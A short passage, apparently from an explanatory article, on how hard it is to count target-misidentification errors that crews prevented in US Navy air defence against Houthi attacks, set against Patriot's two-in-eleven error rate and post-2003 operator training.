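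Errors that crews prevented are harder still to count. More than 30 American warships took part in the recent fighting, and by the time of the Gettysburg shootdown the Houthis had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times, which suggests that crews usually identified their targets correctly. But that figure counts Houthi attempts, not American launches, so it doesn't give an error rate like Patriot's two in eleven. It also omits cases where an operator doubted a label, checked it and held fire, which is what the training introduced after 2003 was supposed to achieve.
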